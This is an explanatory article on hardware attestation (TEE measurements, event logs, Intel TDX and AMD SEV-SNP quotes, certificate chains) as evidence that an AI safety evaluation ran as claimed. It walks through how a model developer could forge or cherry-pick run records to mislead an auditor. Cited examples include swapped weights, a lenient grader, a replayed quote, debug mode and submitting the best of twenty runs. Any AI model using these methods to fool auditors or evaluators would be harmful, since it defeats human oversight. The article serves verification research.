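# Hardware attestation for AI workloads: measurements, nonces and whether an operator could forge a run record

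## What attestation is asked to prove about an AI run

In hardware attestation, a processor signs a statement of the software it has loaded so that someone elsewhere can check what is running. A cloud customer, for example, can demand this statement before sending confidential data to a rented machine. AI governance researchers have proposed also using attestation as evidence about a particular computation, such as a safety test, a training run, or a model's answers to its customers.

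In a hypothetical case, a developer wants an outside auditor to accept that its 70-billion-parameter language model is safe enough to release. The developer runs 1,000 test prompts through the model on an eight-GPU server that it owns and keeps in its own building, and a grading program counts 12 unsafe answers. The auditor then receives a log with the model version, settings, prompts, answers, start and end times, and score. The auditor was not in the building and has no copy of the model, but must decide whether to believe the log.

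The developer here is the operator, which controls the machines and produces the record. The auditor is the relying party, which acts on the result. The auditor would like a run record, which is a signed account of one computation that covers its code, model, inputs, settings, outputs and time.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, always yields 32 bytes. At two bytes per parameter, the invented model fills about 140 gigabytes, and changing any one parameter produces, for all practical purposes, a different hash. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a design for running safety benchmarks on protected hardware, requires two properties of the function. Nobody should be able to work back from a hash to a file that fits it, or find two files with the same hash.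 A developer who had two sets of prompts with the same hash could show the auditor one and run the other.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer signs a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the message. A valid signature shows that someone holding the private key signed that exact message.

The auditor still has to know whose key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder, and certificates can form a chain. A chip maker uses its root key to certify an intermediate key, then uses the intermediate key to certify the key inside an individual chip. The auditor follows the chain from the chip's key up to a root key it already trusts.

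The developer can sign the log with its own key. *Position* (2026), an argument for technical standards in AI governance, points out that signatures expose later alterations and tie a discrepancy to a specific actor, but do not guarantee that the underlying evaluation is correct. The log may already have been false when the developer signed it. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) argues that such a log is weak because every field comes from the same software whose integrity is in doubt. Sokolov compares it to a log that an aircraft's crew write themselves. A flight recorder is different because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. Attestation is an attempt to give a computer something closer to a flight recorder.

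### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

The hardware used for attestation is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that isolates a program or virtual machine from the rest of the computer. The usual industry definition, from the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), is an environment that provides some level of assurance that unauthorised parties cannot read or change the data in use inside it, or change its code.

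An enclave is a TEE that protects part of one program. The programmer moves the sensitive part inside and treats everything else on the machine, including the operating system, as potentially hostile. Early enclaves had little memory, which made machine learning difficult. A confidential VM is a TEE that protects a whole virtual machine, which is a software-defined computer with its own operating system. One server can run many virtual machines. Ordinary AI software fits inside a confidential VM with few changes, but the protected boundary then contains much more code, all of which the auditor has to consider.

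A TEE can isolate any program, so an auditor could not tell from isolation alone which program was loaded. The platform therefore also takes a measurement, a hash that identifies the code and data loaded into the TEE. It signs the measurement with an attestation key that the hardware protects, which produces a signed statement called a quote.

The components arrived over roughly two decades. In the early 2000s, computer makers began to fit Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), small chips that hold keys and sign measurements of the software a computer has started. A TPM relies on other components for those measurements and cannot alone guarantee that they are correct. Intel brought enclaves to its PC processors in 2015 with Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which the security blog Unmitigated Risk describes as a design for copy protection on desktop computers. AMD followed in 2016 with SEV, which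 encrypts the memory of whole virtual machines. Cloud companies wanted to use these features on shared servers. The first side-channel attacks on SGX, which infer secrets from traces such as timing, date from 2017, and the Foreshadow attack read arbitrary SGX memory in 2018. Google, Microsoft, Intel and others founded the Confidential Computing Consortium in 2019. AMD's SEV-SNP (2021) and Intel's TDX (2023) are the confidential virtual machine designs now in wide use on servers, and Nvidia extended the trusted execution environment to the GPU with its H100 in 2022.

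### Who does what in an attestation

Vendors use different words for the parties to an attestation. In January 2023, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published a common vocabulary in *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. *RFC 9334* defines each role by what it produces and consumes. Five of the roles matter for the invented run.

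| Role | Task | In the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The developer's server, with its CPU and eight GPUs |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues a result | A checking service, run by the auditor or a third party |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The auditor |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The makers of the CPU and GPUs |
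| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that approved software should produce | Whoever builds or approves the evaluation software |

The remaining two roles belong to the people who set the verifier's and the relying party's acceptance rules.

This architecture does not guarantee that the verifier, attester and relying party are separate, though Sokolov treats their separation as its structural advantage over a self-report. Birkholz and colleagues state that one entity may take on several roles at once, in any combination. A developer who owned the server, ran the verifier and supplied the reference values would fit the architecture's definitions while approving its own software. Whoever sets up the audit has to keep the roles separate. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, sees the same problem in a design for public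 agencies that score grant proposals with a language model. An agency that maintains its own list of approved measurements has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci would rather give the list to a regulator or another independent body.

The endorser, here the chip maker, is harder for the developer to replace. Its certificate covers a key that should exist only inside the chip, so the developer cannot simply write a valid quote. This protection fails if the key leaves the chip, and *RFC 9334* warns that in many cases a device's owner must not be able to extract it.

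### The operator as claimant

Vendors built confidential computing mainly for tenants who rent a machine from a host, supply the software, and fear that the host will read or alter what that software does. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* (Reshetova and Bilbao) describes the misbehaving host as a new type of attacker for Linux developers. This attacker is local to the machine, loads the guest's firmware and kernel, and controls the guest's communication with most of the hardware. The tenant asks for a quote to find out whether the host has loaded the right firmware and kernel.

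In the hypothetical run, the developer is both tenant and host. It supplies the software inside the confidential VM, owns the server, and makes the claim that the quote is meant to support. The auditor is neither tenant nor host. Isolation shields the developer's program from the developer's own administrators, even if that program was written to falsify grades. The auditor therefore benefits mostly from the measurement and from having an independent reason to trust the code that matches it.

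The developer also has physical possession of the server, with unlimited time and no witnesses. The industry definition, from the Confidential Computing Consortium, counts the infrastructure owner and anyone else with physical access among the parties a TEE may have to keep out. But the consortium's stated goal is to make such attacks economically unattractive, and it concedes that nation states and some academic institutions may weigh the costs differently, as might a developer with a valuable release at stake. It considers basic physical attacks, such as monitoring the memory bus, within the scope of confidential computing, and prolonged or invasive ones outside it. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) states that the threat model for confidential VMs excludes physical protection altogether. Users currently trust a cloud provider to guard the building,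 but a quote does not identify who hosts the machine, so a remote user cannot tell from it whether the machine has that protection.

Hardware designers have long had to treat a device's owner as the adversary. Those who built copy protection did so from the start, and those who build phones do so when they must keep certain keys from users. The combination of an adversarial owner, data-centre equipment and a high-stakes claim about AI is less familiar.

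The closest working counterpart to the invented run avoids this combination. Schnabl and colleagues ran three benchmarks of 500 prompts each on a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, inside Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which protect whole virtual machines. The model's owner and the auditor each send encrypted files to the TEE, which publishes a signed statement linking the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data to the result. The prototype worked but was slow, producing 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second on CPUs, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an unprotected GPU. It also required both sides to trust Amazon, which owned the machines and had no part in the dispute, whereas the developer in the invented run has no such third party.

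Published assessments are cautious about relying on attestation when the operator is the adversary. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that TEEs isolate code even from the hardware's owner, but says that using them for governance on AI accelerators still needs research and development. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use. The adversaries it considers include an operator who subverts attestation or lies about which model is deployed, and it finds none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state-level operator. Even for ordinary cloud tenants, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI considers confidential computing insufficient on its own to secure an entire system.

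### How a run record can be false

Here, a record is false if it misstates what ran. Attestation does not establish whether 1,000 prompts are a good test of safety. Bicakci states that a poor model or a flawed scoring rubric, consistently applied, will produce a perfectly attestable evaluation.

The simplest thing to lie about is which software ran. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, use the term computational integrity for the assurance that an output came from running the stated program on the stated input. They note that it is not uncommon for organisations to claim, or be suspected of claiming, to run one program while running another. The hypothetical developer could test a version of the model with extra refusal training and release the version without it. It could also keep the same model but make the grading program more lenient, or add a hidden instruction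 before every prompt.

A record can also give the wrong time. The developer might present a quote from March as evidence about a run in September, after several updates to the model. The TEE's clock can't be relied on to prevent this, because in many designs the time comes from outside the TEE, and Reshetova and Bilbao list a false time among the inputs a hostile host can supply. Auditors can counter this with a nonce, an unpredictable value that the quote must include.

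Genuine evidence can also come from the wrong machine. A developer could keep one properly configured server to produce quotes and run the prompts on another, where it could edit the answers. For this reason, *RFC 9334* calls for a secure association between evidence and the environment it describes. With eight GPUs, the developer could also use a partial version of this trick by protecting the CPU but leaving some of the GPUs that do the arithmetic unprotected.

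The developer could also tamper with the inputs and outputs by replacing the forty most difficult prompts with easy ones, changing the sampling settings, or rewriting a dozen answers before they reach the log. Bicakci lists close equivalents, in which the model receives a filtered version of the submission or an insider alters the scores after the model has produced them.

Sokolov tested small versions of three of these falsifications on a software emulation of a TPM. Sokolov used a different digest to represent a swapped model, replayed an old quote against a new nonce, and paired a forged outcome with a valid quote. A simple verifier caught all three. The experiment shows that the checks work together as a protocol, but an emulated chip has no physical defences, so it does not show how well a real one would resist attack by its owner.

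Omitted runs are a different problem, because every record the auditor sees may be true. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of answering each prompt unsafely, independently of the others, so that a typical run of 1,000 prompts yields about 20 unsafe answers. If the developer repeats the evaluation twenty times, the best run will have 12 or fewer about half the time. The developer can then submit that run and delete the other nineteen. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which considers how states could check each other's large-scale AI work, treats hidden or deleted certificates as a separate problem from whether a declared workload matches its description. The TEE does little to help, because the host can still stop a confidential VM at any time, and a signature on one record doesn't show how many others there were.

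## How software and model weights are measured

Some of the falsifications above put the wrong files on the server, such as a substitute model or a more lenient grading program. Measuring the files shows that they differ from the declared ones.

A server starts in stages, so hashing a single file is not enough. Firmware loads the operating system's kernel, the kernel starts a container (a package that holds a program and the libraries it needs), and the program in the container loads the model's weights. The platform has to combine the hashes of all these items in a small register and prevent later software from rewriting what earlier software recorded.

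### The extend operation

The register starts at zero, and each new item changes it by the same rule, called the extend operation:

new = H(old || H(item))

H is the hash function, and the two bars mean that the inputs are joined end to end. For three items, the steps are:

- R1 = H(0 || H(firmware))
- R2 = H(R1 || H(kernel))
- R3 = H(R2 || H(evaluation program))

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses a toy rule that multiplies the register's old value by 7, adds the item's number and keeps the last three digits. The firmware is 3, the kernel is 5 and the program is 8. The register starts at 0 and goes to 3, then 26, then 190. If the kernel and the program swap places, it ends at 208. If the developer substitutes an altered kernel numbered 6, it ends at 197.

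With the toy rule, anyone can calculate an item that brings the register to a chosen value, which a real hash function must prevent. After loading the altered kernel, the developer could extend the register with one more item, numbered 811, and the value would return to 190, because 7 × 197 + 811 = 2,190. With SHA-384, a hash function that yields 48 bytes, the best known method of reaching a chosen value is to guess, which would take around 2^384 attempts. The hardware also prevents software from setting the register directly. Software can only read or extend it, and only a restart resets it to zero.

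The hardware does not check what the new item is. Intel's TDX specification (2025) defines the extend operation as SHA384(RTMR[i] || x), where x is any 48-byte value the software supplies. On Linux, a program extends one of these registers by writing 48 bytes to a special file (Linux kernel documentation, 2025). A dishonest kernel could therefore write the hash of the approved evaluation program and run a different one.

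As a defence, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control. Trustworthy firmware would record a malicious kernel's hash before the kernel ran, and the kernel could not remove it afterwards. This chain needs a first link that the software cannot fake, so the platform itself measures what it loads at launch.

### Launch measurements and run-time registers

| Register | Hash | What it covers | After launch |
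|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX: MRENCLAVE | SHA-256 | The enclave's initial pages, with their positions and permissions | Fixed |
| Intel TDX: MRTD | SHA-384 | The confidential VM's initial memory | Fixed |
| Intel TDX: four run-time registers (RTMRs) | SHA-384 | Whatever software in the VM adds | Extendable |
| AMD SEV-SNP: launch digest | SHA-384 | The VM's initial memory and starting processor state | Fixed |
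| TPM: platform configuration registers (PCRs) | Usually SHA-256 | Whatever the firmware and operating system add | Extendable |

SGX has only a launch measurement. The processor hashes the enclave as the host loads it and finalizes the digest before the enclave runs. The enclave's own code has to hash any script or weights file it reads later. A TPM has a bank of registers that other components extend, but no launch measurement.

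TDX combines the two approaches. The TDX module, an Intel program that stands between the host and its confidential VMs, calculates a digest called MRTD while the host builds the VM. When the host adds a page of memory, the module adds the page's address to the digest. A separate command adds the page's contents, 256 bytes at a time. Intel lets the loader leave a page's contents out of the digest if the VM's own code will wipe the page before use, so anyone who relies on MRTD also relies on that code to wipe it. MRTD typically covers the VM's firmware. The firmware and the software that runs after it record their measurements in the four run-time registers, which Intel modelled on those of the TPM.

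SEV-SNP has no run-time registers, so a VM that needs them usually relies on a TPM emulated in software. AMD's security processor builds the launch digest from 4-kilobyte pages. For each page, it hashes a structure that contains the current digest, a hash of the page's contents, and the page's type, permissions and address, and the result becomes the new digest. A 4-megabyte firmware image therefore takes 1,024 updates. The host may hand over memory in larger blocks, but the security processor hashes them as if they were 4-kilobyte pages, so the block size does not affect the digest.

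Some pages enter an SEV-SNP machine without a hash of their contents. AMD provides a page type for memory that the processor encrypts but does not measure. The host also supplies a page that describes the processor's features, and the security processor checks these values without measuring them. Both pages' types and addresses still go into the digest. The Linux kernel project's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* points out that a host that avoided the checks by supplying an ordinary page would change the measurement.

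AMD also lets a tenant supply the expected digest in advance in a signed block, and the launch fails if the actual digest differs. In the invented run, the developer is the tenant and would fill in this block, so the auditor still has to compare the digest with an independent reference value.

Intel and AMD both offer fields that the host fills in when it creates the VM. Intel suggests using them to identify the owner or a workload-specific configuration, and AMD provides 32 bytes that its firmware does not interpret. The developer could put a hash of the evaluation settings in such a field, but the hardware would report the hash without checking it. The hash would be evidence of the settings used only if measured code inside the VM compared it with the actual settings and stopped when they differed.

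### Replaying an event log

The VM also keeps an event log because a register's 48 bytes do not show which files went into it. Each log entry gives the digest for one extension and usually a description.

The verifier replays the log by starting from zero and extending with each logged digest in turn, then compares the result with the register value in the signed quote. If they match, the log contains the same digests, in the same order, as the hardware received. The verifier then looks up each digest in its list of reference values.

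The log does not need separate protection, because replaying an edited log gives a value that does not match the register. If the developer in the toy example deleted the altered kernel's entry, the replay would give 29, but the register would still hold 197.

The descriptions are less reliable than the digests. An entry might read "approved weights" beside the digest of a different file, so the verifier has to match on the digest. On the Linux kernel mailing list (2024), one developer suggested a plain-text log in which software hashes each whole line and extends the register with the result. Changing a description later would then also break the replay, but the software could still write a false line to begin with. Another suggestion in the same exchange was to start each log with the register's current value, so that a verifier could put several logs in order.

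Linux can produce such a log automatically through its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of the kernel that hashes files before programs read or run them. IMA was designed to work with the TPM. In a white paper on run-time integrity, Intel adapts IMA to extend a TDX register instead. A client program sends the log and the quote together to the verifier.

A policy determines which files IMA hashes. One built-in policy covers all programs that run, files mapped into memory as executable code, and files that the administrator account opens for reading. Weights are data, not executable code, so an inference server running under an ordinary account could read all 140 gigabytes without producing a log entry. The auditor would need both a custom policy that includes the weights and a measurement of that policy.

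### Measuring the invented run

If the developer's server uses TDX, the table shows one workable arrangement for the parts of the evaluation that the CPU side can measure. The GPUs have their own firmware and produce separate evidence.

| Item | What does the hashing | Where the hash goes |
|---|---|---|
| The VM's firmware | TDX module | MRTD |
| Kernel, its start-up options and the initial disk image | Firmware and boot loader | Run-time registers |
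| Operating system files, container and evaluation code | Disk-building tool, before the run | Kernel's start-up options, as a root hash |
| Weights | Disk-building tool, before the run | Run-time register, as a root hash extended by a start-up program |
| Settings file | Start-up program | Run-time register |

The root hashes come from a disk-integrity scheme such as Linux's dm-verity, which divides a read-only disk into blocks, typically of 4 kilobytes, and hashes each block. It then groups those hashes into blocks and hashes them again, until one hash, the root, is left. The 140 gigabytes of weights make about 34 million blocks. A block holds 128 hashes of 32 bytes each, so four further layers are enough to reach the root, and the whole tree takes up about 1.1 gigabytes.

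The kernel checks each block against the hash tree when reading the block. Changing a single parameter changes the hash of its block, and therefore the root hash. The verifier needs only the root hash and a reason to trust the kernel.

A container also has a digest, which covers its files and configuration. The start-up instructions should name this digest rather than a label such as "latest", because whoever runs the container registry can move the label to a different container. The settings file should hold every setting that might change the answers, including the sampling temperature, maximum length, random seed and any system prompt. The prompts and answers need separate commitments because they belong to a single run, not to the software.

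Hashing the whole weights file before the evaluation starts would be simpler. One modern processor core with hardware support for SHA-256 can plausibly hash 2 gigabytes per second, so a 140-gigabyte file would take 70 seconds. At half a gigabyte per second, it would take 280 seconds. Either delay is acceptable for a test that an auditor will rely on.

The simple method is vulnerable mainly because the host controls the disk. The host could supply the approved weights when the VM calculates the hash and different weights when the inference server reads the file again. To prevent this, the program has to keep the bytes it hashed in protected memory and use those bytes, or the kernel has to check each block at every read, as dm-verity does.

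Bicakci's design for grant scoring measures a similar set of items: the inference program, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the security settings. For the weights, Bicakci allows either a direct measurement or a verifiable pointer to an encrypted copy.

### EnclaveX

Launch measurement is of limited use if someone can log in to the VM afterwards. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem in Kubernetes, which many companies use to deploy containers. A Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential VM and act with full privileges, while the VM's launch measurement remains correct.

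EnclaveX adds a second measurement, of the application. The user writes a policy that lists the permitted measurements and sends it to a checking service, which runs in its own TEE. When the VM boots, the platform measures the firmware, and the measurements then continue up to the kernel and a kernel module. The checking service examines the evidence from the VM and its GPU and issues a signing key to the module. The system then hashes the machine-learning application, and the module signs the hash. If the hash satisfies the policy, the service releases the application's secrets, such as decryption keys. An administrator who changed the program would not receive the keys. The module also disables memory dumps so that the administrator cannot use them to copy keys from a running program.

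Schambach and colleagues timed 100 attestations on a server with an Nvidia H200 GPU. Attesting the VM and GPU took 1.1611 seconds on average, and the application step added 0.0147 seconds, or about 1.3%. But the test application did nothing except exit. A computer hashing 2 gigabytes per second would hash only about 29 megabytes in 0.0147 seconds, so the result doesn't show how long it would take to measure a large model. The standard deviation of the application step's time was also ten times its average.

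The setup used pre-production Intel hardware whose quotes the standard library could not verify, so the researchers did not verify them. They also skipped GPU measurements that their verifier did not recognise, and installed the module's signing key by hand. Two of the four authors are affiliated with Scontain, the company that develops the software EnclaveX is built on.

For the invented run, the most useful part of EnclaveX is the conditional release of keys. If the auditor controlled the policy and the 1,000 prompts were encrypted, only a program with an approved measurement could read them. The paper does not mention hashing the weights, so the auditor would have to add that. EnclaveX leaves memory encryption to the confidential VM, whose encryption does not separate one program in the VM from another, so the application's isolation from an administrator inside the VM depends on software.

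### Where reference values come from

A measurement is useful only to someone who knows what value to expect. For the evaluation code, the best way to get that value is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. The auditor can then read the source, compile it and calculate the expected hash. Ordinary builds are often not reproducible because compilers insert dates or folder names, or process files in a varying order. Without a reproducible build, the auditor has to trust someone else's claim that the program matches the source.

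The launch measurement also depends on how the host assembles the VM. On AMD's earlier SEV design, the VM's owner must calculate the expected value exactly as AMD's processor does, according to the documentation for QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines. On SEV-SNP, the measurement includes the starting state of each virtual processor, so the same software has different expected values with 32 and 64 virtual processors. Intel's launch measurement, MRTD, excludes the corresponding control structures.

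Few auditors will compile a kernel and firmware themselves. They can instead use manifests, lists of approved hashes that a supplier publishes and signs. Bicakci proposes a manifest with hashes for the model, rubric, prompt template and inference program. The agency would sign it when it adopts its policy and place it in a transparency log, a public append-only list. The developer in the invented run could do the same before the evaluation, so that it could not later change the reference values to match whatever it had run.

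A verifier can also accept software based on who signed it instead of its exact hash. SGX records the identity of an enclave's signer, and newer versions of TDX can report a signer, a product number and a version number for software in the VM. The verifier could then accept, for example, version 5 or later from a named signer, without needing a new reference value for every update. This would be a poor rule for the auditor if the developer were the signer, because the developer could sign a lenient grading program and give it an acceptable version number.

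Weights have no equivalent of a reproducible build. An auditor cannot realistically repeat the training of a 70-billion-parameter model, and a repeat would probably not produce identical weights, so the reference value must come from the developer. It is still useful because it commits the developer to one particular file. If the developer later releases a model with a different hash, the released file is not the one that was evaluated.

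Comparing hashes shows whether two model files are identical, but not how similar they are. Companies often compress a model before release by storing each parameter in fewer bits, which changes the hash completely even if the model behaves almost the same. The auditor should therefore ask for an evaluation of the exact file that customers will use.

### What was loaded and what later ran

A matching measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it can be trusted. The auditor can read the evaluation code, but relies mostly on other people's reviews for the VM's kernel, drivers and machine-learning libraries, which run to millions of lines.

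Measured code may also load code that nobody has measured. Python programs import modules while they run, and some machine-learning tools can download extra code along with a model. If the evaluation program loads plug-ins from a writable folder, changing the plug-ins doesn't change the program's hash. Adapters, which are small files of adjustments that an inference server applies to a language model's weights, create a similar problem. The developer could load an adapter that makes the model refuse more requests, and the hash of the 140-gigabyte weights file would still be correct.

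If the evaluation program reads its sampling temperature or a hidden instruction from a value that the host supplies at start-up, the developer can change the results without changing the program. A remote command line gives the developer even more control. The approved software should therefore have no remote login, load code only from the measured disks, and reject any setting that is not in the measured file. The auditor has to check the source code to confirm that the software meets these requirements.

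Memory can also change after the measurement. If a bug let a specially written prompt take control of the inference server, the registers would keep their old values, and a quote signed after the attack would contain the same measurements as one signed before it. IMA would not detect the change, because it hashes files when programs open them and does not monitor memory afterwards, although Intel presents it as protection for run-time integrity. EnclaveX has the same gap. Schambach and colleagues found no measurable slowdown compared with an ordinary confidential VM, which they attribute to the system handling only attestation and not otherwise interfering with the model's work.

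Intel allows the host to update the TDX module, the layer beneath the VM, while the VM is running, and the VM does not directly detect the update. A later quote contains the measurement and security version of the module that was present when the host created the VM, but only the security version of the current one. Intel designed updates on the assumption that each one installs a more secure module. The auditor could request one quote before the 1,000 prompts and another after them to reveal any change in security version between the two.

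## The signed quote and how it is checked

After the 1,000 prompts have run, the developer's server can send its measurements to the auditor in a quote. The quote contains the measurement registers and details of the processor and the VM's configuration, all signed so that the auditor can detect any alteration.

### The fields of a quote

Intel (2023) divides a TDX quote into a 48-byte header, a 584-byte body, and a block of variable length that holds the signature and certificates. The signature covers the header and body, 632 bytes in all. These are the fields the auditor needs most:

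| Field | Size in bytes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Format version and TEE type | 6 | The layout of the quote, and whether it comes from SGX or TDX |
| Platform identifier | 16 | A value that stays the same across quotes from one machine |
| Security version | 16 | Patch levels of the components that TDX depends on |
| TDX module measurement | 48 | Hash of Intel's module |
| VM attributes | 8 | Debug flag and other security settings |
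| MRTD | 48 | Launch measurement of the VM |
| Run-time registers | 192 | Four registers of 48 bytes each |
| Report data | 64 | Any value that software in the VM supplies |
| Signature | 64 | Signature over the header and body |

The debug flag is a single bit. In debug mode, the host has access to the VM's memory and processor state, so the developer could change an unsafe answer before the grading program counted it. The launch measurement would be the same with or without debug mode, so the auditor could detect debug mode only from the flag. Intel advises distrusting any VM with a debug flag set.

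Other attributes also need checking. For example, one controls whether the processor raises an exception inside the VM when the VM accesses memory it has not yet accepted from the host. Intel says this setting can affect security, depending on the VM's operating system.

The report-data field is the only field that the attested software can set to any value it chooses when it requests the quote. Intel suggests using it for a nonce from the verifier, a hash of a larger piece of data, or a public key from a key pair that the VM has generated. In the invented run, the evaluation program could put the SHA-256 hash of its results file in the first 32 bytes and the auditor's nonce in the other 32. As with the run-time registers, the hardware does not check what the software writes, so the auditor has to use the measurements to identify the program that filled the field.

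The platform identifier distinguishes one machine from another but does not show who owns the machine or where it is. An auditor could inspect the developer's server in person, note its identifier, and look for the same value in later quotes.

AMD calls its quote an attestation report. It is 1,184 bytes long, according to Google's *abi.go*, a source file from an open-source library for checking these reports. The last 512 bytes are the signature, and the signed part includes a 64-byte chip identifier. The report also contains the launch digest, security versions, a policy that shows whether the host may debug the VM, and 64 bytes of report data.

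### From the local report to Intel's root key

An Intel processor first produces a local report rather than signing the quote directly. To request the report, software in the VM gives the TDX module 64 bytes of report data. The module collects the VM's measurements, and a processor instruction adds the module's own measurement and a message authentication code (MAC). A MAC resembles a signature, but the same secret key both creates and checks it. Only the processor and certain enclaves on the same machine can use that key, so the auditor cannot check a local report.

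The VM passes the local report to the quoting enclave, an SGX enclave that normally comes from Intel and runs outside the VM. The quoting enclave has the processor check the report's MAC, then signs the report with its attestation key to produce the quote. The developer, as host, runs the service that contains the quoting enclave and provides the channel between the enclave and the VM. The developer can therefore block a request for a quote, but if it altered the local report on the way, the MAC check would fail.

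The quoting enclave generates the attestation key itself, so Intel has no certificate for that key. A second Intel enclave, the provisioning certification enclave, supplies the missing link:

1. The quoting enclave puts a hash of its new public key in a local report about itself and sends both the key and the report to the provisioning certification enclave.
2. The provisioning certification enclave checks the MAC, which shows that the report came from an enclave on the same machine. It also checks that the hash matches the key.
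3. It derives the platform's provisioning certification key from secrets in the processor and signs the report with it.
4. Intel issues a certificate for the public half of the provisioning certification key. An intermediate Intel key signs this certificate, and Intel's root key certifies the intermediate key.

The auditor follows the chain in the opposite direction, from Intel's root key through the intermediate key, the provisioning certification key and the attestation key to the quote.

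Intel also lets whoever runs the attestation infrastructure use a quoting enclave from another supplier, and states that trust is then no longer rooted in Intel. In the invented run, a quoting enclave written by the developer could skip the MAC check and sign whatever measurements the developer chose. The auditor can guard against this by checking the quoting enclave's own measurement, which is in the report signed with the provisioning certification key, against the value Intel publishes.

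Intel cannot issue the certificate until the developer registers the server. When the server first starts, its firmware prepares a manifest that describes all its processors and contains the keys they share, encrypted so that only Intel's registration service can read them. Intel's enabling guide for TDX explains that the service uses the manifest to recognise genuine processors and then generates the certificate. The developer must register again after adding or swapping a processor and after some firmware updates. Registration is done online or by copying files to another computer, so it gives Intel no evidence of where the server is or what else is connected to it.

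### AMD's shorter chain and the version for cloud providers

On an AMD server, the security processor signs the quote itself, normally with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which is specific to one chip at one firmware level. According to the IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service*, AMD certifies the VCEK with an intermediate key for the whole product family, and certifies the intermediate key with its root key. Anyone can download these certificates from AMD. Google's library finds the right VCEK certificate from the chip identifier and security version in the quote, according to its documentation on pkg.go.dev.

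Cloud providers can use a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) instead. AMD derives this key from a seed it has allocated to the provider, and the provider's host software loads the key into the processor. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) places the VLEK under its own intermediate key, which is also under the AMD root key for that product. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a VM can select which kind of key signs its quote.

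A VCEK certificate identifies a chip, while a VLEK certificate identifies a cloud provider, which could help a cloud customer find out who hosts the machine. The developer in the invented run says it used its own server in its own building. Unless AMD had enrolled the developer as a cloud provider, a quote signed with a VLEK would suggest that the quote came from a rented machine elsewhere, so the auditor should insist on a VCEK.

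### Security versions

Vendors regularly find flaws in the firmware and microcode that protect a TEE. When they fix one, they normally raise the security version so a verifier can recognise machines that lack the fix. Intel aims to make such changes twice a year.

A developer might keep a flawed version and claim to have the new one. Both vendors prevent this by making the signing key depend on the version. AMD derives its signing key, the VCEK, from the security version and secrets in the chip. *AMD SEV PKI*, documentation from the confidential-computing company enclaive, explains that the chip can derive the key for its current version or any earlier one, but not for later ones.

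A one-way hash can provide this property. Suppose the version 6 secret is the hash of the version 7 secret. Version 7 firmware can calculate the version 6 secret by hashing its own, but version 6 firmware cannot calculate the version 7 secret. If a flaw in version 6 exposed its secret, the version 7 secret would remain safe, and verifiers could reject every quote signed at version 6.

Intel's provisioning certification key also depends on the platform's security version. To request a certificate from Intel's certification service, the owner supplies security versions and an encrypted platform identifier. The quote then shows that the platform is at least as up to date as the level in the certificate.

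On AMD machines, the host can set the firmware version that appears in quotes. The developer could use this setting to understate the version but not to overstate it, and understating it would only make the auditor more likely to reject the quote. Rollback is a greater concern because, according to the Linux kernel documentation, the host can return to the old firmware after installing a new version, until it issues a command that commits the new one. AMD's quote includes both the committed and current versions, so the auditor can require both to be recent.

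Intel's security version has 16 components, which the verifier compares one by one with a table that Intel publishes. In a simplified example with two components, a machine needs at least 5 for the first and 3 for the second to count as up to date. A machine that falls short of that but has at least 4 and 2 counts as out of date. A server with 6 and 2 is out of date, because the newer first component does not make up for the missing patch in the second.

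### The verification algorithm

A verifier needs several files from the vendor besides the quote. Intel calls them collateral, and they include certificates, lists of revoked certificates, the table of security versions and the expected identity of the quoting enclave. With the collateral and the auditor's reference values, verification of a TDX quote goes as follows:

1. **Parse the quote.** Read the format version and TEE type, split the remaining bytes into fields, and reject any unknown format or incorrect length.
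2. **Check the signatures and certificates.** Start from a copy of Intel's root certificate obtained independently of the developer. Follow the chain to the provisioning certification key, and use that key to check the signature on the quoting enclave's report. Confirm that this report has the quoting enclave measurement Intel publishes and the correct hash of the attestation key. Then use the attestation key to check the signature on the 632 bytes.
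3. **Check revocation.** Confirm that Intel signed the revocation lists, that they are current, and that none of the certificates appear on them.
4. **Check the security version and debug flag.** Compare the security version with Intel's table and decide whether the result is acceptable. Reject the quote if any debug flag is set or another security attribute has the wrong value.
5. **Compare the measurements.** Compare MRTD with its reference value. Replay the event log, compare the results with the four run-time registers, and look up each logged digest.
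6. **Compare the report data.** Hash the results file the developer sent, add the expected nonce, and compare the 64 bytes with those in the quote.

For an AMD quote, step 2 is shorter, because the VCEK signs the quote directly. Step 5 has no run-time registers to compare.

Intel's verification library carries out the first three steps and compares the security version with Intel's table. Intel says the library does not check the contents of the quote's body, and leaves the verifier to check the debug flag, measurements and report data. The library could therefore report success for a quote from a server running a lenient grading program.

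Bicakci reduces the relying party's task to three checks: a valid signature under the manufacturer's certificates, a measurement that matches an approved manifest, and a fresh nonce. A verifier that made only these checks could accept a VM in debug mode or a processor with a publicly known flaw. Neither gap matters much if the host is honest, but the developer in the invented run could exploit both.

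### What each failure would mean

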